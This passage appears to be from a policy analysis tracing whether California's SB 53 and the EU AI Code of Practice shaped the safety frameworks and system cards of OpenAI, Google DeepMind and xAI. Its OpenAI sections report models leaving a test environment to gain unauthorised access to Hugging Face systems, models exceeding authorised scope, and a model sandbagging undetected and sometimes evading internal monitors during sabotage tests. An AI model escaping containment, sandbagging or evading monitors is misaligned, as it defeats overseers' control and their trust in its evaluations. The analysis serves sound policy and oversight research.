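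The commitments attached to the tiers are loose. OpenAI writes that it uses the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". Before deployment, it runs evaluations that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier, then makes a holistic judgement. It "may" ask outside experts for help. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't link specific safeguards to any tier.

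### The evidence that law caused the document

OpenAI writes in the document that this "is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's Act, and that it also serves as the public summary of the framework the EU Code requires. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI later told Fortune the document explains how the company's practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

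OpenAI's 20-page account of its legal compliance is close to a smoking gun, as Anthropic's compliance document was. OpenAI would have had little reason to produce it without a law to comply with.

OpenAI's framework takes its thresholds for deaths and damage from SB 53, along with the list of crimes in its definition of loss of control (murder, assault, extortion and theft). Its coverage of manipulation comes from the EU Code, as does its promise to decide every six months whether to update the report on each of the most capable models. Like Anthropic, OpenAI combined the two regimes in one clause, promising a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update.

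We can therefore be highly confident that the two sets of rules together caused the document. We are less sure that SB 53 alone would have been enough, because OpenAI already had a public framework. METR had found all nine of its common elements in that Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could have argued that it needed nothing more for California. Anthropic's example may also have contributed, since OpenAI could see from December how a competitor had separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones.

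When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies "relevant parts" of it to regulatory obligations. By that account, OpenAI wrote the document to describe its practices in the regulators' terms, so we shouldn't expect its testing to have changed much.

### The five months before it

OpenAI appears to have used its Preparedness Framework as its framework under SB 53 from January until May, and the first public dispute about the company's compliance depended on that document's wording.

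The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026 and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. Midas said that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without them.

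OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that Midas had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it said it had no definitive test for autonomy, and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In the report it released with the model, OpenAI had tried to clarify that wording.

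Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher gives Midas's own account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed with Calvin. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI defended its reading of the framework, which matters more for the question of causation than who read the clause correctly. In the replies Nolan reports, the company did not argue that the Preparedness Framework was a voluntary policy with no legal force. This is modest evidence that OpenAI also regarded it as the framework SB 53 required.

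If so, OpenAI arguably made a material modification in May when it gave that role to another document, and SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for such changes. OpenAI's announcement describes what the new document does, but not why the company needed it or why it released it on 28 May, so we have to compare the possible reasons for the date ourselves.

California's 1 January deadline is the weakest explanation for when OpenAI published the document. A company that thought it needed a new document by then would have published one in time, as Anthropic and xAI did. SB 53 may still have been a reason OpenAI wrote the document, but it doesn't explain why the document came out 21 weeks after the deadline.

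The start of EU enforcement on 2 August 2026 fits better. OpenAI published the document 66 days earlier, which would have left the AI Office time to respond before it could impose fines. The document also serves as the public summary under the Code, and European fines could be far larger than California's. The AI Office may have asked for changes in one of its private compliance dialogues, but there is no public sign of this. But the test is easy to pass, because any date in the spring or early summer would have looked like preparation for August.

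Criticism is the third possible cause. The Midas allegation came about 15 weeks before the new framework and gave OpenAI a reason to stop using the Preparedness Framework for legal purposes. The older framework links specific safeguards to specific ratings, so a critic can point to a rating and ask where the safeguards are. The new framework has no such links, so a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would be unlikely to arise under it. The same concern about enforceability could explain some of Anthropic's looser promises.

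However, Anthropic's compliance document has a similar structure. Gallagher criticises it for defining tiers without attaching binding mitigations to them, and Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused a company of breaking SB 53. Lawyers probably prefer this kind of document even without a recent public dispute, so the looseness of OpenAI's framework is only weak evidence that criticism prompted it.

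The approaching European date explains the timing somewhat better than any other single cause, but the criticism may also have played a part. OpenAI could have decided in February that it needed a separate legal document and then aimed to finish it before August. A draft dated before the GPT-5.3-Codex release would largely rule out criticism as the reason OpenAI started work.

### Whether the reported tests changed

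If the new categories changed the tests OpenAI reports, its system cards published after May should differ from earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published five weeks before the new framework, is a baseline for that comparison. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 under the Preparedness Framework, with specialist testing for advanced cyber and biological capabilities.

OpenAI published its first card after the new framework on 26 June, for a preview of the GPT-5.6 models. In it, OpenAI again used the Preparedness Framework, rating the models High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July for the full release, gives the same ratings.

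In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini, its main points were that OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to the preview or full release of GPT-5.6 or to GPT-6 Astra, and that it had not published an assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it invests heavily in evaluating emerging risks and shares its findings through its system cards and frameworks. It also repeated that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach.

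Some of the criticism is overstated. Forlini writes that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories, but the GPT-5.6 card has long sections on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical capabilities. She also writes that OpenAI committed to different mitigations for each tier, but the framework contains no such commitment.

For some risks, the missing tiers are mostly a matter of labelling, because a reader can work them out from what OpenAI reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This nearly matches the definition of Tier 3 for cyber offence. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models, by contrast, could not autonomously attack hardened targets from start to finish, which suggests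 a lower tier.

The Preparedness Framework has no rating that covers loss of control. The GPT-5.6 card has no section under that name, but it has sections on alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend), undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test). The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, contributed some of the results. The GPT-6 Astra card similarly has chapters on alignment and monitorability (how well humans can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning).

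Some of these results bear directly on the new tiers. OpenAI reports that Astra could sandbag without detection in adversarial tests, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably" evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. Assigning a tier would require judging whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably", and OpenAI does not make that judgement in the card.

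The claim that the new categories changed OpenAI's reported testing therefore fails a hoop test. Suppose these cards had a 10% chance of including no tiers and no loss-of-control section if the categories had changed the reporting, and a 95% chance if they had not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.1, which reduces a prior probability of 50% to about 10%. These probabilities are illustrative. The cards count as one piece of evidence because OpenAI probably made a single decision about their format. The June card is weak evidence by itself, since OpenAI may have planned most of it before May, but the Astra card came out 14 weeks after the framework.

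OpenAI may still have tested its models against the new tiers. Under the framework, OpenAI puts the results in a separate Safety and Security Model Report for each model, and also publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting". The system cards could look the same whether or not OpenAI assigned tiers in the reports it gives the AI Office, so they provide almost no evidence about unreported testing.

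OpenAI's legal position is less secure because its framework treats the Model Report as the public "transparency report" that SB 53 requires. That report has to cover loss of control but not manipulation, so a missing assessment of loss of control could matter under SB 53 even if OpenAI had sent a complete one to Brussels.

The later cards show little sign of change. Two from October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), follow the Astra card's sequence of safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assesses capabilities under the three Preparedness categories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews that card and quotes its ratings, which all use the High or Critical thresholds from the voluntary framework. His outline includes alignment and monitorability but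 has no section on loss of control. He skips material he considers routine, so his outline is good evidence of the card's structure but doesn't prove that no tier appears anywhere in it.

The GPT-6.2 card contains one new result relevant to loss of control. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first model it had released with that rating. Self-improvement is the part of the loss-of-control tiers that OpenAI does not describe as exploratory. But OpenAI has tracked this category since April 2025, and the obvious reason for the rating is that the model was more capable than earlier ones.

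By November, OpenAI had also had two months to respond to Midas. Adding tier labels for cyber and biological risks would have taken almost no effort. OpenAI kept its usual ratings, which suggests that it believes its reading of the framework is right, or that it did not want to imply that its earlier cards were deficient.

### The July incident and the new tests

OpenAI's reported testing changed in 2026, and the company gave an incident in July as the reason. Two models it was evaluating had left their test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the company called it a potential "warning shot" about loss of control.

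When it announced *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had built a new evaluation "informed by the Hugging Face incident". The evaluation measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. Six days after release, the company added a warning to the Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

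This is smoking-gun evidence that the incident led to a new test, because OpenAI names the incident and the test reproduces the type of behaviour involved. A loss-of-control category would also call for this kind of test, so someone who knew only that OpenAI adopted the category in May and reported the test in September might credit the law. OpenAI could have been responding to both the law and the incident, but it cites only the incident.

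OpenAI writes in the Astra card that it also introduced strict controls on training and evaluation after the incident. Soon afterwards it concluded that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and it strengthened the controls because the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model even inside the company. It encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. It also paused work that did not meet the new rules.

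Two causes are explicit in this account, an incident and a more capable model, and a voluntary policy determined how OpenAI responded to the model. Public criticism may have contributed too. Four days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project as saying that the models in the incident already seemed to meet the Critical definition. After that, OpenAI would have found it hard to give its next, stronger model a lower rating. SB 53 may have made it riskier for OpenAI to ignore its own threshold, but OpenAI doesn't mention the law as a reason for any of these controls.

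### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a 2025 public letter to Governor Newsom in which the company warned about the cost of state rules for smaller companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

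OpenAI now wanted the law to cover models that companies are still training or evaluating. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

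The incident explains the timing and content of OpenAI's request very well. OpenAI made the request a month after the disclosure, and its definition closely describes what its own models had done. Constantin, citing Politico, reports that California's disclosure rules had not covered the incident, so OpenAI was asking legislators to close a gap that its models had exposed.

The main alternative explanation is that experience with SB 53 changed OpenAI's mind. After nearly eight months under the law, the company may have found it less burdensome than it had feared. But in that case it would probably have asked for changes to the parts it had experience with, such as frameworks and transparency reports. OpenAI concentrated instead on monitoring during development, where the existing law had done least, so the law's contribution was to provide a statute that could be amended.

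OpenAI was generally willing to accept regulation before the incident, so the incident does not explain that willingness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from June, discusses a policy blueprint in which OpenAI proposed evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, but also called for a federal law that would displace state AI laws. Within about two months, OpenAI had gone from proposing to override laws like SB 53 to asking California to extend one. OpenAI could consistently want stronger state rules until a federal law passes, but its emphasis had clearly shifted, and the July incident is the most obvious event in between.

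Competition is another possible motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that more demanding rules could create a "moat" around established developers, because newer companies would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. He added that the protections might also be necessary.

Small companies would remain exempt from most of SB 53's duties unless California lowered the revenue threshold, which weakens the moat argument. OpenAI had a more immediate competitive reason to want the amendment. It said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal requirement would impose similar costs on its large rivals. OpenAI had adopted many of those safeguards because of the incident, so this motive depends on the incident too.

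We are fairly confident that OpenAI would not have made this request in August without the incident. The competitive motive probably made the request more attractive, but OpenAI had that motive the whole time it opposed the bill. If California adopts the amendment, OpenAI's monitoring of models in development will predate the legal duty, so the baseline for judging the law's effect on the company will have to include that monitoring.

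## Google DeepMind and the spread of harmful manipulation as a listed risk

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote one compliance document for both California and the EU, so it is often hard to tell which rules led to a particular clause. Harmful manipulation is an exception because the EU Code requires signatories to assess it and SB 53 does not, so a company that starts listing it is more likely to be following the EU Code. Google DeepMind added the category in September 2025, months before OpenAI or Anthropic did.

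### A duty that only one law contains

The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) names four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess these four, whatever other risks they identify. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation centres on the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among the public or people who make high-stakes decisions. It particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

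In AGORA's copy of the Act, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent to harmful manipulation. The closest category is extortion or "theft by false pretense" by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one incident could meet that definition. A campaign to swing an election almost certainly would not, because it would not normally kill people or destroy property, and humans would probably be directing it. The Act also treats deception by a model as a reportable incident, but only when the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring.

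This difference is much more useful for telling which law a company responded to than for telling whether it responded to a law at all. Suppose a company would add manipulation with probability 0.9 if responding to the Code, and 0.1 if responding only to SB 53. Seeing the category then favours the Code over SB 53 by nine to one. But if the company was already studying persuasion and had a 0.5 chance of adding the category on its own initiative, seeing it favours the Code over that explanation by less than two to one.

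### From the draft Codes to Google's framework

Companies knew about this requirement long before it was final. The first draft of the Code, from 14 November 2024 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025), already included "persuasion and manipulation" among its risks, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, renamed this risk "large-scale, harmful manipulation" and gave election interference as an example.

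Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework seven weeks later, on 4 February 2025. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises it as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. The framework did not yet include manipulation as a category. The Commission published the final Code in July, Google signed it, and the duties began in August.

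Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, followed on 22 September and added harmful manipulation as a third kind of misuse, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. For each kind, Google sets a Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google called the level exploratory and recommended fairly modest security for models that reach it, reasoning that this kind of harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself.

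The legal explanation passes the hoop test on timing, but the test is easy because anything Google did after November 2024 would pass it. The change between the two versions is more informative, because Google left the category out when the Code was a draft and added it in its first framework after the Code became final. This is weak, straw-in-the-wind evidence that Google acted because the duty had become binding.

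The name is somewhat better evidence of the Code's influence. "Harmful manipulation" is the Code's term, and its drafters were using it nine months before Google did. But Google's definition shares only a few ideas with the Code's, such as high stakes and influence over the course of a conversation, and a company copying a legal requirement could easily have copied more.

The Code's influence is clearer in the rest of version 3.0. Google divides its risk assessment into identification, analysis and acceptance determination, which are the Code's three stages in the same order. It also promises to check whether the framework is suitable for managing "systemic risk", the European term. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the new version, described misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut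 down" their operations. The final Code defines loss of control with the same three verbs, which the second draft's definition did not use. Together these matches are close to conclusive evidence that the Code shaped version 3.0. They are weaker evidence that the Code led Google to add manipulation, because Google could have rewritten its framework in the Code's terms and still added that category for its own reasons.

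Google gives such a reason. Flynn and colleagues write that the new level "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. They also credit experts in industry, academia and government, and evolving best practices, but they don't mention a law. The omission is a failed smoking-gun test, but it is only weak evidence against a legal cause because Google didn't name a law as the reason for any other change in version 3.0 either.

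The research is the main rival explanation. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had "developed a new suite of evaluations" that used human participants to study manipulation, according to *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Studies with human participants take time to design and run, so Google had probably started well before September. But research alone explains why the category was missing in February and present in September only if the work reached a useful stage in between. Google could also have sped up the work because it expected the duty.

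Companies may also have helped put manipulation on the Code's list. The drafters said in the second draft that, in choosing risks, they considered among other things established practice, meaning that existing work by developers or scientists had shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed. OpenAI was still tracking persuasion under its 2023 framework at the time. Work like this may have led the drafters to see manipulation as something that could be assessed, and they then required every signatory to assess it.

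To roughly estimate whether Google needed the Code to add the category at about this time, we can start from even odds and use illustrative ratios. The order of events might be 1.5 to 2 times as probable if the Code was necessary as if it was not. For the category's name and the Code's language elsewhere, the ratio might be 1.6 to 2.7. Google's stated reason and its existing tests point the other way, with a ratio of perhaps 0.63 to 0.71. Together, these ratios give a 60% to 79% probability that the Code was necessary. The evidence against SB 53 as the cause is much stronger, since legislators had passed the bill only nine days earlier and it contained nothing about manipulation.

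### Whether the category came with tests

Google's reported testing did change. Two months after version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) included harmful manipulation as one of four risk domains, along with CBRN, cybersecurity and AI research.

Google DeepMind (2026) described its method the following March. Researchers recruit participants, record their attitudes, and randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first gets material that doesn't involve AI, the second talks to a model not explicitly told to manipulate them, and the third talks to a model that was. The researchers then measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act on those attitudes. This lets Google measure both efficacy (how far a model succeeds in changing people) and propensity (how readily it uses manipulative tactics).

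These tests go far beyond adding a heading to satisfy a regulator, but they don't establish the cause. The Code requires rigorous evaluations of each specified risk, so a company that took this duty seriously would run studies like these, but so would one that was interested in the subject anyway.

Listing the risk did not make Google's model more cautious than its competitors'. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request without any attempt to bypass its safeguards.

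The experiment measured whether models would try to change people's beliefs, whereas Google's threshold concerns whether they could change them enough to cause severe harm. A model can therefore fail the experiment's test and still be below Google's threshold. But the two companies with the more cautious models were the ones that did not list manipulation in their voluntary frameworks, so a company's list of risks is a poor guide to how its models behave.

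### OpenAI and Anthropic: listed for regulators only

OpenAI and Anthropic put manipulation in their compliance documents and left it out of their voluntary ones.

| Company | Before the final Code | After it | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Not a category in version 2.0 | Added to its voluntary framework, September 2025 | One exploratory level |
| Anthropic | Not a category in its voluntary policy | Added tiers to its compliance document, March 2026 | Tiers it describes as "nascent" |
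| OpenAI | Dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework, April 2025 | Listed in its compliance document, May 2026 | None |

OpenAI's case is the clearest. It dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, while it was still free to choose, even though three drafts of the Code had already listed the risk. Thirteen months later, it listed manipulation in a document for regulators, defining it as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which is almost exactly the Code's wording. It has not restored the category to its voluntary framework.

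Anthropic's voluntary policy appears never to have included manipulation as a risk category. The company published its compliance document just before SB 53 took effect and added the manipulation tiers ten weeks later, in the first revision. That order would make sense if Anthropic met California's deadline first and then added what the EU required. The only evidence for the order is Anthropic's own changelog.

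A risk category that appears only in a compliance document is stronger evidence of a legal cause than one in a voluntary framework. Companies add risks to voluntary frameworks for many reasons, including research, criticism and the example of competitors. Most of those reasons can't explain why a risk would appear only in the document for regulators, so the simplest explanation is that the regulators required it. For OpenAI, this pattern might have a probability of 0.6 if the Code was the cause and 0.02 if it was not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 30. The combined ratio for Google is 1.5 to 3.8. Both figures are illustrative, but only very different assumptions would reverse their order.

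The law may have changed companies' practices least in the cases where its role is clearest, since a company that lists a risk only because it must has little reason to do more than the rule requires. OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation, while Google has a threshold and a programme of experiments.

OpenAI also seems to have borrowed from Google. In version 3.0, Google warned that its approach was exploratory, "subject to further research, and may be substantially changed over time". Eight months later OpenAI used almost the same words about its own approach. It applied them to "this risk tier", although its section on manipulation doesn't define a tier. OpenAI's drafters most likely adapted the caveat from Google's document, which did have a level, though both companies could have used a common source. If OpenAI did borrow from Google, it listed the risk because of the Code but learned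 from a competitor how little it needed to promise.

Microsoft had also added manipulation to its listed risks by February 2026, and xAI assessed it that April in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Several companies began listing or assessing the risk within about eight months of one another, after OpenAI had dropped it. Imitation could explain part of this spread, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic included the category only in documents for regulators.

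### The lost "2x" and the stronger version 3.1

In version 3.0, Google also loosened its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Previously, a model reached the threshold if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Google replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates", dropping the 2x example and the dates. Removing the dates changed the threshold itself, because Google could now count the faster progress of recent years as part of the historical rate, which makes acceleration harder to demonstrate.

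No rule required this change. SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds, and the second draft of the Code favoured tiers on a fixed, comparable scale, which would have been a reason to keep the number. SB 53 could still have contributed indirectly, as it may have with Anthropic's looser promises, because it is easier to prove that a company has crossed a numerical threshold than a vague one.

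Other edits in version 3.0 fit that explanation. Zhu found that Google weakened 17 commitments, strengthened seven and added eight. Google replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", and changed a promise that safety cases "will be updated" to say that they "may be". A cautious lawyer might have asked for all of this, but so might a safety team that wanted more flexibility. Google also allowed itself to consider the safeguards on competitors' models when deciding whether a release was acceptable, which suggests that competition was a factor too. The evidence that SB 53 caused the removal of the "2x" is weak.

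Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead mostly strengthened or added commitments. Zhu counted ten strengthened, 11 added and six weakened. Several of the changes match particular legal duties, and some of those matches suggest the influence of one law more than the other.

| Change in version 3.1 | Closest match in the rules | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Google decides whether a later version of a model is a "substantial modification" | A framework must explain how the company decides when a model is substantially modified | SB 53 |
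| Security covers "unauthorized modification" of model weights as well as theft | A framework must cover unauthorised modification or transfer of weights | SB 53 |
| A new security level protects against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | The Code defines insiders and non-state groups as two separate classes of threat | EU Code |
| A new section describes internal governance | Both sets of rules call for governance measures | Either |
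| Google will review the framework every year, where it had promised to update it | Both sets of rules require a yearly review | Either |

SB 53 also probably influenced how Google treats internal use. In version 3.1, Google promises to periodically assess the risk from models that might be able to evade oversight, including when its own staff use them. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal use and specifically mentions models that circumvent oversight. Version 3.0 already defined the ability to evade oversight, so the law can explain at most the new assessments.

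Google doesn't cite a legal reason for any of these changes. The framework's only explicit connection to SB 53 is a footnote that lists work that informed it and links to Anthropic's announcement of its compliance document for the Act. The link shows that someone at Google knew how a competitor had responded to the law, but not that Google was doing the same. The matches in the table are better evidence. One or two could be coincidence, but five in a single revision make it very likely that Google's drafters were consulting the legal requirements.

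The date is harder to explain. Google published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, almost exactly halfway between the start of SB 53 and the start of EU enforcement. If Google had revised the framework to meet a deadline, it would probably have published it in December or closer to August. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, notes that this was the first version without a press release. Google instead added a short note to its September announcement, saying that new, lower capability levels would help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

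The lower levels cover CBRN weapons and models that might evade oversight. They account for part of the stronger balance, but more capable models would have given Google a reason to add them even without any law. Both sets of rules allow several tiers, so the levels don't help decide between the explanations.

Google raised the recommended security for manipulation but left its exploratory threshold unchanged and added no lower level. It also kept the looser threshold for AI research, without the "2x".

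## xAI: documents that appeared just before legal dates

xAI, which develops the Grok models, twice acted just before new rules took effect, whereas Google's April 2026 revision matched the rules' wording but not the date of any deadline. Two days before the EU duties began, xAI announced that it would sign the EU Code's safety chapter, and it renamed and revised its framework two days before SB 53 took effect. But it has never explained publicly what it changed in the framework or why, so the only evidence for tracing the law's influence is dates, titles and wording.

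Zhu compared the five versions of the framework and counted the material changes at each revision.

| Version | Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Nearest legal date |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20 February 2025 (second draft) | 1 of 42 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 20 August 2025 | 17 of 42 | 10 | 7 | 18 days after EU duties began |
| 30 December 2025 | 1 of 43 | 3 | 5 | 2 days before SB 53 took effect |
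| 30 June 2026 | 24 of 48 | 10 | 10 | 33 days before EU enforcement |

Leaving aside the second draft, which xAI issued ten days after the first, the revision closest to a legal date changed the fewest commitments.

### A deadline xAI set for itself

xAI published its first draft on 10 February 2025, when the Seoul commitments fell due. In it, xAI (2025) wrote that the framework would apply only to future models "not currently in development". It left its thresholds as "X%" or a similar placeholder, with an example beside each, and said it planned to release an updated version within three months.

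*xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported in mid-May that xAI had missed this deadline, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) gave the date as 10 May. Both credit the Midas Project with noticing, so they are close to a single source. Both also place the Seoul summit in February 2025, nine months after it took place.

xAI was still at least three months late. Its second draft (xAI, 2025) repeated the three-month plan, which would move the deadline to 20 May at the latest, and Zhu's collection contains no further version until 20 August.

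xAI let a voluntary deadline pass despite press coverage, then met a statutory one two days early. We would expect this if legal deadlines influenced the company more than its own promises did. But the December revision was also a smaller job, with nine material changes compared with 34 when xAI turned the draft into a final policy, so it may have been easier to finish on time.

### How much a date is worth

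A publication date near a legal deadline is evidence that the law prompted the publication only if that date would have been unlikely without the law. Suppose a company responding to a law has a 50% chance of publishing in the last three weeks before it takes effect, while a company with no such law would publish on a random day of the year, and so has a 5.8% chance of publishing in those weeks. The likelihood ratio is 8.7, enough to raise the probability that the company was responding to the law from 50% to 90%.

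If other causes had a 25% chance of producing a date in the same three weeks, the ratio would be only 2 and the probability 67%. On these assumptions, we can be 90% confident from the date alone only if other causes would produce such a date no more than about one time in 18.

The fair window for judging whether a date is a coincidence is the one the tracer would have accepted before seeing the date. A random day has only about a 0.5% chance of falling in the two days before a deadline, but using that figure for 30 December would make the date look more improbable than it is, because 12 December would have looked almost as suspicious.

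The choice of law raises the same problem. About 500 days separate xAI's first draft from its June 2026 framework. If a researcher would have accepted any of six legal dates in that period as the cause, the three-week windows before those dates would cover about a quarter of it. A document published on a random day would have a one in four chance of looking like a response to some law.

Companies don't publish at random either. They publish around product launches, scandals and contracts, and in the summer of 2025 xAI had all three.

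### Why August 2025

xAI said on 31 July that it would sign the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It signed none of the Code's other chapters, so the European Commission expects it to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. xAI therefore chose the one chapter that requires a safety framework, though it already owed the public a framework, which made that chapter cheaper to sign.

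The August date fits the Code's timetable. The European Commission requires signatories to confirm their framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that they have a model covered by the strictest rules. If xAI gave notice on the first day of the new duties, it had until 30 August. The date of its notice isn't public, and the timetable allowed some flexibility. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office accepted that signatories might need some time to implement the Code fully.

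Three other causes could have produced a framework in August:

- **The Seoul commitments.** These explain why the document exists and much of what it contains. The two risk categories and most of the benchmarks come from the February draft. They don't explain why xAI finished it in August and not in May.
- **Criticism over Grok 4.** xAI released this model in July without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) covered the omission on 17 July, five weeks before the framework appeared. This explains the timing about as well as the Code does. It would help to know when xAI first published a safety report on Grok 4, because a report issued alongside the framework would suggest that xAI was answering its critics.
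- **Government contracts.** AgentWiki, a weak source that cites xAI's own website, lists a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July. A defence customer might want to see a written policy. But the references to national security and government agencies in the August framework were already in the February draft, so the contract left no visible trace.

The August text contains one possible sign of the Code's influence. xAI (2025) called its limits "risk acceptance criteria", a term that appears in the Code but not in the February draft. The term is also common in risk management, so the match is weak evidence.

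The omissions in xAI's August framework are more telling. It has no category for harmful manipulation and none of the measurable tiers that the Code requires for its four specified risks. It also weakened a February commitment that had been a step toward the Code. xAI had promised to have qualified external red teams attack its safeguards, but Zhu found that the August version no longer mentioned outsiders.

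xAI could have had a framework in the Code's format with little effort. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, with sample wording based mainly on the Code, and anyone may copy it freely. METR updated it on 13 August, a week before xAI published, and METR had based an earlier version on the Code's third draft. xAI's August framework doesn't resemble either.

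We can roughly estimate the probability that xAI would not have finished its framework around this time without the EU duties. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Evidence | Probability if the duties were needed | Probability if they were not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Published within four weeks of 2 August | 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| No manipulation category and no tiers | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.21 to 0.42 |
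| The term "risk acceptance criteria" | 0.39 to 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

If we start from even odds that the law was the cause, we end with a probability between 40% and 60%. The evidence changes the estimate little, mainly because publication on that date was also quite likely under the rival explanations.

### December 2025: California's terms in an August document

The text of the December version links it to California law, so the case doesn't depend on the date. Near the top, xAI (2025) says that the framework "complies with" California's Act. A footnote reproduces the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, and xAI appended a disclosure about its training data under a second California law, AB 2013. The new title, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, is the statute's term with "AI" spelled out. The title alone would prove little, because Meta had used almost the same one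 since February, but xAI had called all three earlier versions a Risk Management Framework.

Several additions follow the statute's list of topics closely:

| Topic in SB 53 | What xAI added |
|---|---|
| National standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices | The US standards institute NIST's risk framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
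| Security of model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer | Encryption, access controls and monitoring "to prevent unauthorized transfer" |
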